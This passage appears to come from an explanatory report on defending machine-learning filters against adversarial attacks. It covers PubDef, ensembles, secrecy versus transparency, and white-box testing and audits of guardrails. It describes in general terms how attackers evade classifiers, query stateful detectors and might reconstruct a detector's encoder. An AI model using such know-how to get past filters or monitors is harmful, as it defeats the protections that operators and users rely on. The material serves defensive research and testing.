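Without a defence, an attacker with a well-chosen public model could fool the target on essentially every image. With PubDef, the best attack raised the error rate on the 10-category images from 3.9 to 11.4 per cent. The defence was weaker on the harder tasks, where the best attack lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points on the 100-category images and by 16 on the large photographs. These are worst-case figures because they assume the attacker knows which of the 264 combinations works best.

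PubDef had trained on only three or four of those combinations. For the two collections of small images, its accuracy under the strongest of all 264 attacks was less than 2 percentage points lower than under the attacks it had trained on. For the large photographs, it was 7.6 points lower. Training against all 24 public models instead of 4 raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered ordinary accuracy by about the same amount. Leaving out either of two groups of models lowered accuracy by around 30 points. A defender may therefore need a varied set of public models more than a complete one.

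An attacker with PubDef's parameters could reduce its accuracy to zero. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough money to train a private surrogate model might get around the defence. They tested it only against small changes to pixels.

PubDef was also vulnerable to an attacker who could query it. Its accuracy on the 10-category images fell from 96.1 per cent to 55.2 per cent after 100 queries per image and to 8.8 per cent after 1,000. Adding noise raised accuracy after 1,000 queries to 79.8 per cent, but lowered accuracy on unattacked images to 88.9 per cent. An adversarially trained model with the same noise scored 78.9 per cent under attack and 85.0 per cent on unattacked images. Most of PubDef's advantage over older training methods disappeared once the attacker could send queries.

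It is unclear whether anyone has run an equivalent test on text. A defender could train a spam filter on messages altered to fool several published filters, but would have to check that each message was still spam. If an alteration removes the advertisement and the message is still labelled as spam, the filter learns to block harmless mail. Attackers can also rewrite a whole message with a language model, which gives them far more freedom than a small limit on pixel changes allows.

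### Combining different models

If a system combines several models that make different mistakes, an input that fools one may not fool the others. An attacker who learns to fool a surrogate that resembles one model then learns less about the whole system.

How much it helps to use several filters depends on how the owner combines their verdicts. Suppose an altered message has a 40 per cent chance of fooling each filter, each filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of legitimate mail, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a message must pass two filters, the spammer's chance falls to 16 per cent, but wrongly blocked mail almost doubles to 2 per cent. If three filters decide by majority vote, only 0.03 per cent of legitimate mail is wrongly blocked, but the spammer still succeeds 35 per cent of the time. When the filters make the same mistakes, the spammer's chance against two of them may stay near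 40 per cent.

DVERGE and TRS each train several models to have different weaknesses. In tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, both did slightly worse under attack on the 10-category images than the best single model with adversarial training. On the 100-category images, TRS was 6 percentage points more accurate than that model under attack but 5 points less accurate on ordinary images. DVERGE, which its developers designed for the 10-category images, barely worked on the 100-category ones. Running several models also takes more computation than running one.

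Choosing at random among specialised models, to hide which weaknesses the model in use has, did not work well either. Sitawarin and colleagues trained four classifiers, each to resist attacks from a different public model. If attacker and defender both chose as well as possible without knowing the other's choice, the defender would be right 73 per cent of the time. A single classifier trained against all four public models did better in this test and was right at least 90 per cent of the time, whichever public model the attacker used.

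Differences between filters could still protect against large campaigns. If each recipient has a different model, as with Proofpoint's second engine, a spammer can't assume that a message that reaches one mailbox will reach the rest.

### The argument over secrecy

Supporters of openness cite Kerckhoffs' principle, that security should not depend on a secret design, and add that outsiders find flaws that developers miss. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers got past 10 methods of detecting adversarial inputs in one evaluation and defeated 13 defences in another. Published descriptions make such evaluations much easier, and without them some developers might have kept trusting their defences.

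The opposing argument is that a secret can be useful even if it will not last. An attacker who has to guess needs more attempts, and each attempt costs money and gives the owner another chance to notice the attack. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) accept that security should not rely on secrecy alone but say that secrecy often helps. How much it helps depends on whether the owner is hiding the design, the parameters or the training data.

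Fenaux and colleagues tested only one small part of the design, whether the target was hardened against adversarial inputs. They ran nine attacks using 181 image models as surrogates or targets. On average, attackers did best with a surrogate that matched the target in this respect. Against ordinary classifiers of small photographs, ordinary surrogates lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points more than the best hardened surrogate. Against hardened classifiers, even the worst hardened surrogate lowered accuracy by 4.6 points more than ordinary ones. For large photographs, the differences were 25 and 1.7 points.

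An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is hardened therefore risks much less, on average, by using an ordinary surrogate. Hiding that a model is hardened protects its owner only when the attacker guesses wrong, and an attacker with two attempts can try both kinds of surrogate. The result matters more for testing, because developers who test hardened models only with ordinary surrogates can underestimate the danger, in some cases by a factor of nearly four, according to Fenaux and colleagues.

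A detector's settings are easier to keep secret. The owner of a stateful defence can announce that it monitors queries without publishing its similarity encoder. Outsiders cannot query the encoder directly and see only which accounts the owner bans. Chen and colleagues estimated that an attacker would learn about 5.6 bits from each banned account, enough to pick one possibility out of about 50. They expected reconstructing the encoder to take thousands of accounts. The owner can also replace the encoder without retraining the classifier, so the encoder is more like a cryptographic key than the classifier's parameters are.

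PubDef's accuracy fell to zero when the attacker had its parameters, so a defence can depend heavily on keeping them secret. An owner who runs the classifier on a server can control access to them, but Sitawarin and colleagues warn that attackers can extract the parameters of a model that runs on users' own devices. Keeping the training data secret is less effective when outsiders can collect similar data.

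Given these differences, a company could compromise by publishing how its filter works and how it performed in tests, while keeping the parameters and the detector's thresholds private. Outsiders could then criticise the method without receiving a copy of the filter to practise attacks on. But they could not check the company's results unless it gave some of them deeper access.

### Why defenders should test with full access

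Vassilev and colleagues say that new defences often appear very powerful until stronger or unforeseen attacks defeat them. They recommend that people who propose a defence also try to break it, though they acknowledge that this is difficult and takes time. They also want researchers to measure robustness and ordinary accuracy together, because a filter that blocks every message would withstand every attempt to get spam through.

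Casper and colleagues argue that testers should have white-box access even when the public will have only black-box access. White-box testers can compute exact gradients and examine the model's internal calculations for weaknesses that ordinary test questions would miss. They can also test each part of a guardrail separately. If a black-box attack fails, the tester may not know whether the filter caught it or the guarded model refused on its own. A later change to the model could then expose a weak filter that had seemed reliable.

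The advantage of white-box access is less clear for text, where gradients are less useful. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that black-box methods, including manual attacks, can compete with white-box ones on language models. They recommend using both because the two tend to find different failures. A defender who tests a text filter only with gradient attacks could miss a simple rewording that any spammer might try.

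*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits should start with black-box access. It treats this as the minimum for an informative audit, because the answers come from the system itself and show how it would behave in practice. Deeper access carries more risks, such as a leak of the model's parameters.

To reduce those risks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run white-box tests through an interface that never lets them copy the parameters, or work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues also note that financial auditors and nuclear inspectors already work with sensitive information. Nobody yet knows how to design an interface that is flexible enough for a thorough audit but doesn't let anyone reconstruct the model. A company's own testers don't need such an interface, because the company already has the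 parameters.

Owners can also use full-access tests to learn how much a filter's protection depends on secrecy. Suppose attackers fool filter A 10 per cent of the time without its parameters and 12 per cent with them, while the figures for filter B are 5 and 100 per cent. B would do better in a black-box test. But if there is more than about a 5 per cent chance that an attacker has the parameters, A has the lower expected rate of successful attacks. An owner who still chose B would know to treat a leak of its parameters as an emergency.
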